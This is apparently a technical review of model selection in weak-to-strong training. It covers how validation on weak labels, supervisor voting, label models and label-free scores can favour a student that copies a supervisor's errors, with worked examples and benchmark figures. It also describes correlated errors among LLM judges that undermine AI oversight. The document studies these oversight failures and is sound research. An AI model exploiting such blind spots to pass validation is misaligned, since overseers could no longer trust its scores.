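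Discarding suspicious labels can make a noisy validation set less useful. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) tested this for a method that corrects wrong training labels in a set of photographs. A random sample of noisy labels worked better as a validation set than samples filtered by hand-made rules, such as keeping only images whose labels agree with those of similar images. Such filters may leave mostly easy examples, which no longer represent the task.

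### Systematic errors and "Weaker Than You Think"

When a weak supervisor's errors follow a pattern, the same pattern appears in the training and held-out labels. A student that learns the pattern repeats the errors on new inputs, which raises its accuracy on the weak labels. Inouye, Ravikumar and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Hyperparameter Selection under Localized Label Noise via Corrupt Validation*, where a whole neighbourhood of similar examples receives the same wrong label. Ordinary cross-validation picked worse settings than a procedure that adds artificial errors to the training labels and leaves the validation labels unchanged. With this procedure, settings that let the model learn local patterns of errors also let it learn the added errors, which lowers its validation score.

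The most direct test of weak-label validation comes from Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*. They examined methods for training language models on labels from hand-written rules. One rule for film reviews, for example, labels a review positive if it contains words such as "beautiful" or "talented", and another labels it negative if it contains "than this" or "than the movie". They used eight English datasets:

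- four text classification tasks (news topics, film reviews, business reviews and types of question)
- two tasks on the relation between things named in a text
- two tasks on finding names of people, places and organisations.

The combined rules were right for 81% of the news articles and 74% of the film reviews, but only 55% of the examples in a task on chemical relations.

They compared five training methods, from plain fine-tuning to methods that reweight or correct suspicious labels. For each, they chose the settings and stopping time in three ways: on clean validation labels, on validation labels from the same rules, or without validation, using five random sets of settings. Two of the methods cannot run without validation data, so the third comparison omits them. They measured success by the relative gain over the weak labels, since a model no better than the rules is not worth training.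 If the rules are right 74% of the time and the model 80%, the gain is 6/74, or about 8%.

All five methods beat the rules when validated on clean labels, but only barely when validated on weak labels. The models chosen with weak labels were no better than those with random settings. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the methods do not work without clean validation data.

The weak-accuracy formula explains this result. A language model can easily detect whether a review contains the word "beautiful", so it can learn the rules' mistakes as well as their correct labels. On film reviews, a student that always predicted the true label would match only about 74% of the rule-based labels, while a student that had learned the rules would match far more. The second student's true accuracy would be close to that of the rules, as was the true accuracy of the models chosen on weak labels.

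Zhu and colleagues observed the drift towards the rules during training. They compared RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a very large body of text, with versions pretrained on only one million and ten million words. Early in training, the fully pretrained model scored higher on clean test labels than on weak ones, despite training only on weak labels. With further training, it moved towards the weak labels. The model with the least pretraining fitted the weak labels faster from the start and struggled to exceed their accuracy at any point. The choice of stopping time probably accounts for much of the benefit of clean validation, because the only other settings searched for plain fine-tuning were three learning rates and three warm-up lengths (the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to its full value).

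They also questioned whether validation is the best use of clean labels. The datasets' clean validation sets contain between 178 and 12,000 examples, and a model fine-tuned directly on them beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case. Direct training also won with far fewer labels, though with fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods, was ahead when it used them for validation. With ten per class, direct training was better on most of the text classification tasks. On one of the name-finding tasks, it needed about 400 clean sentences to do better, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled ones.

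Fine-tuning on weak labels and then on clean ones also worked well, matching or beating more elaborate methods that were given the same further training. But once 50 clean examples per class were available, starting from weak labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets. The clean examples helped most when about half of them contradicted the weak labels, and much less when more than 70% agreed, since the model can't learn where the rules are wrong from examples on which the two labels agree.

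Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *Stronger Than You Think*. They reproduced the results on the existing datasets but argued that these tasks were too simple, with few classes and carelessly written rules. On four of six older datasets, training on clean labels alone needed fewer than 200 of them to match training on weak and clean labels together. On two of their new datasets, more than 1,000 were not enough. Better rules for the chemical task raised the number of clean labels needed from about 800 to 1,600, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The difference from the earlier results is smaller than it seems, because one of the new datasets has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are only about 13 per class.

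The reply does not change the finding about validation, because Zhang and colleagues still used clean labels to decide when to stop training on weak ones. They did not test whether weak labels could be used for that decision.

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor's errors fall between random flips and the errors of keyword rules. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test labels from language models. A small language model does not label from a simple list of trigger words, but if it always gives the same answer to the same input, its errors are not random either. The larger student may be able to learn part of the pattern in those errors, and the more it learns, the less its accuracy on the weak labels indicates its accuracy on the true ones.

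A developer who roughly knows the supervisor's error rate can sometimes detect this. If the supervisor's errors are independent and η is below one half, no student can have a weak accuracy above 1−η. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time and a student matches 90% of its held-out labels, at least 10 of those 90 percentage points come from wrong labels, so the student repeats at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. A score below 80% does not rule out imitation, as the partial imitator in the table shows.

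### Imitation and shared difficulty

Two models can make the same mistakes because some items are hard, even if neither model learned from the other. Suppose 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions are easy and 40 are hard. The supervisor gets all the easy ones right and guesses on the hard ones, so it gets about 80 right. Two students that have never seen the supervisor's labels also get all the easy ones right. One gets 35 of the hard ones right, and the other guesses on them.

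The guessing student gets about 20 questions wrong, and the supervisor is also wrong on about ten of those. If their errors were independent, they would share only four. This student repeats half of the supervisor's mistakes without imitating it, which is more than the partial imitator in the earlier table repeats. Both students would match about 80 of the supervisor's labels on average, although the guessing student's true accuracy is 80% and the other's is 95%, because the supervisor's labels cannot distinguish a good student from a bad one on questions where the supervisor guesses.

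A high rate of shared errors is therefore weak evidence of imitation. An experimenter with gold labels can get better evidence by training another copy of the student on them and counting how many of the supervisor's mistakes it repeats. If that copy repeats 40% of them and the weakly trained student repeats 60%, training on weak labels accounts for the extra 20 points, though some of that increase may come from a general loss of accuracy. Training the copy on gold labels with random flips at the supervisor's error rate would give a closer comparison, because these labels are equally noisy but contain no pattern to imitate. In tasks with many possible answers, the experimenter can also check whether the student gives the same wrong answers as the supervisor, although easily confused classes can produce such matches without imitation.

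The formula holds for either cause, because c affects weak accuracy in the same way, but the cause does affect what a developer can gain from a better selection rule. If the student has imitated the supervisor, an earlier checkpoint or a stronger invariance penalty may produce a candidate without those errors, but if the items are too hard for the student, every candidate may get them wrong.

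## Validating by agreement among several supervisors

With several supervisors, a mistake that only one of them makes shows up as a disagreement. A selection rule can use this by scoring each candidate on its mean agreement with all the supervisors, or on its agreement with their majority vote, with a supervisor held out of training, or with labels that a statistical model infers from the votes. All four rules weaken the reward for copying one supervisor, but they still reward a student for copying mistakes that all the supervisors share.

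### Three supervisors and three students

Suppose three supervisors answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is yes for half of them. Each supervisor is right on 80. All three are wrong on the same 10 questions, and each is also wrong on 10 questions that the other two get right. That leaves 60 questions that all three get right.

The developer has three candidate students. The truthful student is right on all 100 questions. The simulator of supervisor 1 always gives that supervisor's answer, so it is right on 80. The copier of shared errors is wrong only on the 10 questions that all three supervisors get wrong, so it is right on 90. Training on all three sets of labels could easily produce the copier, because two correct labels outweigh a mistake made by only one supervisor, but the questions that all three get wrong have no correct labels.

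| | Truthful student | Simulator of supervisor 1 | Copier of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Mean agreement with all three | 80% | 86.7% | 90% |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with supervisor 3, held out | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with a label model | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Every rule selects the candidate that copies the supervisors' shared errors, because each copied error adds a point to all four scores. The selection regret is 10 points.

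As in the earlier example with two supervisors, the variance of the risks does not help either. It is zero for both the truthful student, whose risk is 0.2 with every supervisor, and the copier of shared errors, whose risk is 0.1 with every supervisor. Only the simulator has unequal risks (0, 0.2 and 0.2), so using low variance as a validation score would rule out the simulator but leave the other two tied.

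### Mean agreement and the majority vote

Mean agreement averages a student's weak accuracy across the supervisors. It therefore ranks students correctly if their errors are independent of every supervisor's errors, or at least equally related to them on average. The simulator breaks this assumption because it matches supervisor 1 perfectly. Its lead over the truthful student shrinks as the developer adds supervisors of the same kind, from 6.7 points with three supervisors to 2.5 with eight.

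Even when supervisors err independently, mean agreement with them can rank a student that imitates them above a truthful one. On any question, the majority's answer agrees with the most supervisors, so a student that reproduces the majority vote always has the highest possible mean agreement. If three supervisors were each 80% accurate and erred independently, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time. A student that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would have a mean agreement of 84%, compared with 80% for a truthful student.

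Independence helps because each added pair of supervisors makes the majority more accurate. With nine such supervisors, the majority is right 98% of the time, and choosing the majority's simulator loses only two points of accuracy. In the example with shared errors, the majority stays 90% accurate no matter how many supervisors of the same kind vote.

Validating on the majority vote treats it as a gold label. This is safe if the majority is almost always right, or if the student's errors are independent of the majority's. In the example, voting removes all the separate mistakes but keeps the shared ones, so the copier of shared errors matches the majority exactly and scores 100%. The simulator disagrees with the majority on its 10 separate mistakes and the truthful student disagrees on the 10 shared errors, so the two tie.

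Combining several weak sources may not remove enough of their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that choosing settings with weak validation labels worked no better than choosing them at random, even though those labels combined the outputs of several hand-written rules.

### Holding out a supervisor

To use a held-out supervisor, the developer trains each candidate on the labels of supervisors 1 and 2 and measures its agreement with supervisor 3. The developer can repeat this with each supervisor held out in turn and average the scores. This method assumes that, for a given true answer, the held-out supervisor's errors are independent of the student's. If the student learned its errors from the training supervisors, the held-out supervisor's errors must be independent of those supervisors' errors.

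When that assumption holds, the rule works well even with few supervisors. If the supervisors are each 80% accurate and independent, a truthful student matches a given supervisor on 80% of the questions, while a simulator of another supervisor matches it on only 68%. In the example, however, the simulator also reaches 80%. Compared with the truthful student, it loses matches on the 10 questions that only supervisor 1 gets wrong but gains matches on the 10 that supervisors 1 and 3 both get wrong.

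More generally, a perfectly truthful student beats a simulator of supervisor 1 only if the held-out supervisor repeats fewer than half of supervisor 1's mistakes. In the example it repeats exactly half, so holding out a supervisor removes the advantage of copying one supervisor's separate mistakes. But a student that copies only the shared mistakes keeps its 10-point lead over the truthful student.

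The held-out supervisor may also resemble the student. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to hard questions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

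This bias may matter less when all the candidates start from the same pretrained model, since they may resemble the judge to a similar degree. It would still distort the choice if some settings made the student resemble the judge more than others did.

### Label models

A label model estimates the true answers and each supervisor's error rates together, from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where the true answer to a question may be unavailable. The algorithm starts from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each supervisor disagrees with that guess, recomputes the probability of each answer, giving more weight to supervisors that seem more reliable, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A developer can then score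 candidates by their agreement with the inferred answers.

The method assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by one supervisor makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The truth is then the only thing that makes supervisors agree more often than chance, so their agreement indicates their accuracy. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, express this as a formula. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the covariance of the answers of supervisors i and j is

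qᵢⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here πᵢ is supervisor i's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on questions whose true answer is yes and its accuracy on those whose true answer is no. The class imbalance b is the share of questions whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no. A supervisor that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of one half, so its covariance with every other supervisor is zero.

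With three supervisors and b = 0, the three covariances determine the three accuracies, provided that the supervisors are better than chance. For supervisor 1, for instance:

(2π₁ − 1)² = q₁₂ · q₁₃ / q₂₃

*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses such triplets of independent sources to estimate label models for weak supervision in closed form. With more supervisors, Parisi and colleagues estimate the accuracies, up to a common scale, from the leading eigenvector of the whole covariance matrix. The older algorithm can settle on a poor solution when it starts from the majority vote, and these estimates give it a better starting point.

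In the example, every pair of supervisors agrees on 80 questions and disagrees on 20. If each supervisor answers yes half the time, every covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula then gives a balanced accuracy of 88.7%, which implies an error rate of about 11%, but the true rate is 20%. The disagreements give the same estimate. Two independent supervisors with error rate e disagree on a share 2e(1−e) of the questions, and setting this to 0.2 gives e ≈ 0.113.

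The wrong estimate fits the votes perfectly. Three independent supervisors with that error rate would, on average, be unanimous on 70 of 100 questions, and each would disagree with the other two on 10, as in the example. The votes would also be the same if all three supervisors were right on the 10 questions where they share an error. Shared errors produce no disagreement, so the label model treats them as correct answers.

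The label model is also more confident in the answers that are less accurate. It gives unanimous answers a 99.8% chance of being right and two-to-one majorities 88.7%, but the unanimous answers are right on only 60 of 70 questions, while the two-to-one majorities are always right. Validating only on the questions where the label model is most confident would therefore make the choice worse. On the unanimous questions, the truthful student scores 86%, while the simulator of supervisor 1 and the copier of shared errors both score 100%.

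In their review *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) explain why three supervisors cannot reveal such a problem. A label model for three supervisors has seven unknowns: two error rates for each supervisor and the share of true yes answers. The votes can form eight patterns, but their frequencies add up to one, so only seven are independent and none is left to test the fit. They also warn that positively correlated errors make the estimated error rates too low.

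If only some supervisors share errors, the label model can also underestimate the accuracy of the others. Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 share 10 errors as before, supervisor 3 errs independently of both, and all three are still 80% accurate. The covariance is 0.6 between supervisors 1 and 2 and 0.36 for each of the other two pairs. The label model then estimates accuracies of 89% for supervisors 1 and 2 and 73% for supervisor 3. A developer who held out the supervisor with the highest estimate for validation would choose supervisor 1 or 2, although supervisor 3 would be the better validator because its errors are independent.

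Walter and Irwig found a possible case of this in real data. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The label model estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of the cases, while the other two missed 24% and 25%. The second may have been less accurate, but correlated errors between the other two could also explain the results.

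### How large the bias is with real supervisors

Suppose two supervisors have the same error rate η and their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. They disagree on a fraction 2η(1−η)(1−ρ) of yes-or-no questions. In the example, ρ is 0.375. A higher correlation raises the held-out score of a student that copies another supervisor, while a perfectly truthful student still scores 1−η. A higher correlation also lowers the error rate that a label model infers.

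*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured η and ρ for language models that judge which of two replies is better. It compared the judges' choices with reference labels from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety. The last three columns below apply the formula to the paper's averages, treating the judges in each row as equally accurate and equally correlated.

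| Supervisors | Error rate | Error correlation | Error rate a label model would infer | Held-out score of a truthful student | Held-out score of a copy of another supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three in the example | 20% | 0.375 | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| Five small open-weight models, RewardBench | 34% | 0.20 | 23% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench | 8% | 0.56 | 3% | 92% | 94% |
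| Five small open-weight models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 35% | 0.29 | 20% | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 0.60 | 9% | 71% | 84% |

In three of the four measured cases, a student that copied one judge would score higher on another judge's labels than a perfectly truthful student would. The copy's lead is largest on PKU-SafeRLHF with the three frontier models, which come from different companies. The same models are much more accurate on RewardBench, but their remaining errors overlap so much that the copy still scores higher.

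Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 language models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared the mistakes of models from different developers within each group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, even after a correction for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. So although better supervisors make fewer mistakes, voting and held-out validation may miss a larger share of them.

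Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, close to the value in the example. The models' majority vote was right only 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if they had erred independently apart from some shared difficulty. Validated against the models' majority vote, a truthful student would score 72% and a simulator of that vote would score 100%, a 28-point lead. With independent errors, the simulator's lead would have been about six points.

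All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method did not solve this problem, as its labels were 70.7% accurate on this dataset, slightly worse than the majority vote. On three other datasets, its accuracy differed from the majority vote's by −0.1 to +0.8 points. Weighting the models by their accuracy on gold labels improved accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so better estimates of each model's reliability would not have helped much.

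Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli points out that the majority answer of 100 people on a contested item may be only the most popular reading of the sentences. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes, compared with 2.2 on the full set.

### Diverse supervisors

The simplest defence is to use supervisors that make different mistakes, but choosing models from different families or providers does not ensure this. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

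Differences in capability helped more. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model on RewardBench was only 0.07, so a less accurate supervisor can be the better validator, even though the small models had an average error rate of 34% and the frontier models 11%. By the same kind of calculation, a student that copies one frontier model scores almost the same as a perfectly truthful student when the developer holds out another frontier model. When the developer holds out a small model instead, the truthful student leads by about 1.4 points. Detecting such a small lead reliably would take over 2,000 labels from the small model, but those labels are cheap to collect.

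Diversity may also improve training itself. Goel and colleagues trained students on weak labels, using 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks. The students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. This relation weakened but remained when they controlled for the difference in accuracy. They caution that it is a correlation, because they could not make one model less similar to another without affecting its abilities.

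### Label models that allow for dependence

With at least four supervisors, a developer can test for some kinds of dependence by comparing products of covariances, as in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015). If four supervisors err independently, then q₁₂q₃₄ − q₁₄q₂₃ = 0, where qᵢⱼ is the covariance between supervisors i and j. With 80% accuracy and balanced classes, every covariance is 0.36, so the two products are equal. If supervisors 1 and 2 share errors as in the example, q₁₂ rises to 0.6 and the difference becomes 0.086, which reveals the dependence. But if all four share the same errors, every covariance is 0.6 and the difference is zero again, so the test misses the dependence.

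Jaffe and colleagues use many such comparisons to sort supervisors into groups. Their model assumes that each group's labels depend on the group's own hidden variable, and it combines these variables so that a large group of near-copies does not outvote the other supervisors. They tested it on programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA. On one dataset, its balanced error was 1.8%, compared with 2.3% for a label model that assumes independence and 4.3% for majority voting. The groups can also help in choosing a held-out supervisor, which should come from a different group than the training supervisors.

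Parisi and colleagues studied a group of supervisors that all follow the same wrong target. If that target is unrelated to the truth and the group is small enough, their method gives those supervisors almost no weight. In simulations where 20 of 100 supervisors formed such a group, the method still recovered nearly all the labels, while majority voting did much worse. The method failed once the group became too large. In the example, the group includes every supervisor, so there are no votes from outside it to contradict the wrong target.

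*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models influences that affect many language model judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It separates direct links between individual judges from factors that many judges share, then by default treats the strongest shared factor as quality. On 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. The default picks the wrong factor if a common mistake or preference is stronger than quality. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples.

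The pattern of errors also affects which method works best. Hossain and colleagues distinguish mistakes that most judges share from mistakes concentrated in a smaller group. When mistakes are concentrated in a smaller group, the average error correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable, so a low average does not show that voting is safe. No fixed rule they tested was best for both patterns, and they used a small trusted set to choose between rules.

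All these methods start from the differences between supervisors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a class of linear students that these differences cannot reveal the error all supervisors share, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

### Consistency checks

A developer can sometimes detect a shared error by asking the supervisors related questions whose answers must be consistent. If a judge compares replies A and B, swapping their order should not change its preference. If one reply is better, a judge that picks the first reply both times must be wrong once. Kohli found that all nine models favoured the reply labelled A despite instructions meant to prevent this. This bias can make their votes agree, but swapping the replies can reveal it without gold labels.

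The developer can drop the inconsistent answers from the validation set or count them as ties. Either change stops the validation score from favoring a student that has learned to prefer the first reply, but errors that stay the same in both orders remain. If every supervisor prefers the longer reply even when it is wrong, they will all choose it before and after the swap, and a student with the same preference will still score higher than a truthful one.

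## Scoring candidates by their own behaviour on unlabelled inputs

A developer can also score candidate students without a supervisor's labels, using only the students' predictions on unlabelled inputs. The available rules measure how confident a student's predictions are, how they cluster, how well they match other students' predictions, or whether they contradict one another.

Most of these rules come from research on unsupervised domain adaptation, where a network trains on labelled examples from one domain, the source, and unlabelled examples from another, the target. The usual objective is the classification loss on the source plus λ times an adaptation loss, which might, for instance, train the network to represent the two domains similarly. Developers must choose λ and a checkpoint without target labels, much as in weak-to-strong training. Unlike the weak labels in that setting, however,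 the source labels are correct, and some of the rules rely on this.

### Confidence and neighbourhoods

The simplest rule is to pick the candidate whose predictions have the lowest average entropy. If a network gives answer k the probability pₖ, the entropy of its prediction is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. This is 0 when the network gives one answer a probability of 1, and about 0.69 when it gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The rule works if the more confident candidates are also the more accurate ones.

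Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, found low entropy useful for several adaptation methods but showed how it can fail. In a toy example, they generated source points from two classes and target points from only one, slightly shifted. A network trained to align the two domains matched many target points to the wrong class with high confidence. Its entropy was very low, so selecting for low entropy would have favoured it over a more accurate network trained without alignment.

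A network that gives the same confident answer to every input also has an entropy near zero. A related score, InfoMax, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so a high score requires the network to be confident and to use all the answers about equally often. InfoMax helps only if the true answers are roughly balanced.

Saito and colleagues proposed soft neighbourhood density instead. They treat the network's output probabilities for each input as a vector, scale it to length one, and compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ between the vectors of inputs i and j. They then turn each input's similarities to the other inputs into weights that add up to one, and average the entropy of these weights over all N inputs:

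Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ/τ)

density = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ

The constant τ is 0.05, which gives distant inputs almost no weight. The density is high when inputs have many neighbours about equally close to them, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest density. This assumes that inputs with similar outputs belong to the same class, so a good network places the inputs of a class close together, while a badly adapted one splits them up.

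For confident answers to yes-or-no questions, however, the score depends only on how many inputs get each answer. With 1,000 inputs, a network that answers yes to 500 scores ln 499, or about 6.2, whether its answers are right or wrong. One that answers yes to 800 scores 6.4, and one that always answers yes scores 6.9. Saito and colleagues warn that a constant output scores very high, and recommend checking that the network has a low loss on the source training data. In weak-to-strong training, that check would only confirm that the student fits the weak labels.

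### Reweighting the source labels

Importance-weighted validation uses held-out source examples but gives more weight to those that resemble target examples. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed a version for neural networks called Deep Embedded Validation (DEV). They train a small classifier to tell source examples from target examples, using the features that the candidate network has learned. With nₛ source examples and nₜ target examples, a source example x gets the weight

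w(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) · P(target | x) / P(source | x)

To estimate the target risk, DEV multiplies the candidate's loss on each source example x by a weight w(x) and averages the results. If the two domains have equally many examples, a source example that looks 80% likely to come from the target has a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely has a weight of 0.25. DEV also applies a correction that makes the estimate less noisy.

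The method assumes that the domains differ only in how common each kind of input is, and that a given input has the same label probabilities in both. It also assumes that every kind of target example occurs in the source. You et al. use learned features partly because raw images from two domains may hardly overlap, which can make some weights very large.

DEV would not solve the problem in Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses. If a network predicts from colour, its features reflect only colour, and red and green digits are about equally common in every environment, so DEV's importance weights are all close to one. DEV would therefore estimate an error rate of 15%, as ordinary source validation does, although the network is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

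DEV uses no target labels but needs correct source labels. With weak source labels, it estimates how well the student agrees with the supervisor on target inputs. If the labelled and unlabelled inputs also come from the same distribution, DEV's importance weights are close to one and it becomes ordinary validation on held-out weak labels.

Circular validation, which *SKADA-Bench* (2024) describes, also implicitly relies on accurate source labels. The developer adapts a model from source to target, uses it to label the target inputs, adapts back to the source with those labels, and measures accuracy against the original source labels. If the original labels come from a weak supervisor, a student that preserves the supervisor's errors through both steps gets the best score.

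### Agreement among the candidates

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes another rule, EnsV, which combines the predictions of all candidates and scores each candidate by its accuracy against the combined prediction. It needs only the candidates and unlabelled inputs. It assumes that different candidates make different mistakes, which cancel out when their predictions are combined.

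Students trained on the same weak labels may well share their mistakes, and whether a majority vote favours students that copy the supervisor's mistakes or truthful ones can then depend on which settings the developer tried. Suppose there are a hundred candidates, from five penalty strengths with twenty checkpoints each. If three of the strengths are too weak to prevent imitation, sixty candidates repeat the supervisor's mistakes and outvote the other forty. If only two are too weak, the truthful candidates are in the majority.

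A developer can also turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy. Earlier work, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the disagreement between two networks trained with different random seeds closely tracks their error rate on new examples from the training distribution, provided that their combined confidence is well calibrated. Baek and colleagues extended this idea to new distributions. They studied hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks, and on many of these the accuracies followed a straight line after a rescaling:

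Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When accuracies followed such a line, agreement between pairs of networks followed one with nearly the same a and b. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement of every pair on source and target inputs, then use it to predict a candidate's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for a standard image task, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network that is 90% accurate on the original test set, this line predicts 81.4% accuracy on the new one, close to the 80.6% predicted by the line fitted to true accuracies.

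A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement on the target, had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight datasets with a clear line and about five points on two without one. It also worked for checkpoints from a single training run, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two image tasks. Developers can check whether the agreements fall on a line before they trust the estimate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists the question-answering dataset SearchQA among those where accuracies do not fall on a line. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the method systematically overestimates accuracy when the data contain spurious correlations, which are the reason for using invariance methods.

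If a is positive, the simple version of the rule also ranks candidates in the same order as source accuracy. If the source labels are weak, the top candidate is therefore the one that best matches the supervisor. When the source and target inputs have the same distribution, a is about 1 and b about 0, so the predicted accuracy is roughly the weak accuracy.

### Benchmarks

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 selection criteria on ten adaptation algorithms in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*. In the main experiment, they trained six of the algorithms on 21 pairs of image domains, with ten hyperparameter settings and twenty checkpoints per setting. For each criterion, the table shows the average target accuracy of the selected networks and the rank correlation between the criterion's scores and target accuracy over all candidates. The best new criterion, V-measure, compares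 a network's predictions with clusters of its features.

| Criterion | Uses source labels for selection | Target accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | No | 66.3% | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on held-out source labels | Yes | 65.6% | 0.50 |
| InfoMax | No | 64.5% | 0.36 |
| Low entropy | No | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | No | 34.5% | −0.15 |
| Oracle selection | No (uses target labels) | 69.9% | – |

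An ordinary network without adaptation, chosen by source accuracy, reached 63.5%. Selecting by low entropy or soft neighbourhood density therefore did worse on average than skipping adaptation. Saito and colleagues, by contrast, found neighbourhood density close to the best possible choice in 80% of their cases. Part of the difference may come from the candidates, because Ericsson and colleagues also varied the learning rate. This can produce badly trained networks with nearly constant outputs, which get good density scores.

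The failures were worse when the algorithms adapted a finished network without access to the source data. One such algorithm, TENT, adapts a network by lowering the entropy of its predictions. On images of everyday objects in four visual styles, choosing among TENT's settings by low entropy gave an accuracy of 2.4%, even though the candidates included the unadapted network, whose accuracy was 57.0%. A low score is weak evidence of accuracy once training has directly optimised that score.

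Correct source labels can be very informative. For the BSP algorithm, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports an average rank correlation of 0.87 for accuracy on held-out source labels, compared with about 0.4 for five versions of BNM, a score for confident and varied predictions. A developer with only weak labels cannot use accuracy on correct source labels, the better of these two criteria.

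In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions for medical images. They trained more than 80,000 networks with ten adaptation algorithms and tested 13 label-free rules, including entropy, soft neighbourhood density and DEV. The tasks were to recognise Alzheimer's disease, pneumonia and glaucoma in images from a different hospital, patient group or type of scan. Averaged over eleven such transfers, the best candidate reached 84.5%, while the one chosen by the best rule for each transfer reached 78.2%. The second figure is optimistic because finding the best rule for each transfer required target labels.

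The same score could be reliable for one algorithm and misleading for another. On one transfer, BNM's scores had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 for another's. Comparing checkpoints across algorithms was harder still. On a brain-scan task, the loss on source labels had a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm, but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten best-scoring checkpoints of every algorithm. A score that works for choosing a checkpoint within one V-REx run may therefore be useless for choosing between V-REx and group DRO.

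Averaging the predictions of the networks that the rules selected reached 78.0% without knowing the best rule in advance. But on one chest X-ray transfer it reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best rule, because the average included poor networks.

### The scores of a supervisor simulator

None of these benchmarks includes a student that has learned a supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and gets 200 wrong in a pattern that a student can learn. A student that acts as a simulator copies all the supervisor's answers with near certainty. A truthful student answers every question correctly, but training with the logarithmic loss pushes its confidence towards 80%, because 80% of the supervisor's labels match its answers.

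| Rule | Truthful student | Supervisor simulator | Preferred student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 0.50 | Near 0 | Simulator |
| High neighbourhood density | 6.21 | 6.21 to 6.29 | Simulator or tie |
| DEV or agreement on the line, with weak source labels | Matches 80% of labels | Matches 100% of labels | Simulator |
| Agreement with an ensemble of mostly truthful students | 100% | 80% | Truthful student |
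| Agreement with an ensemble of mostly simulators | 80% | 100% | Simulator |
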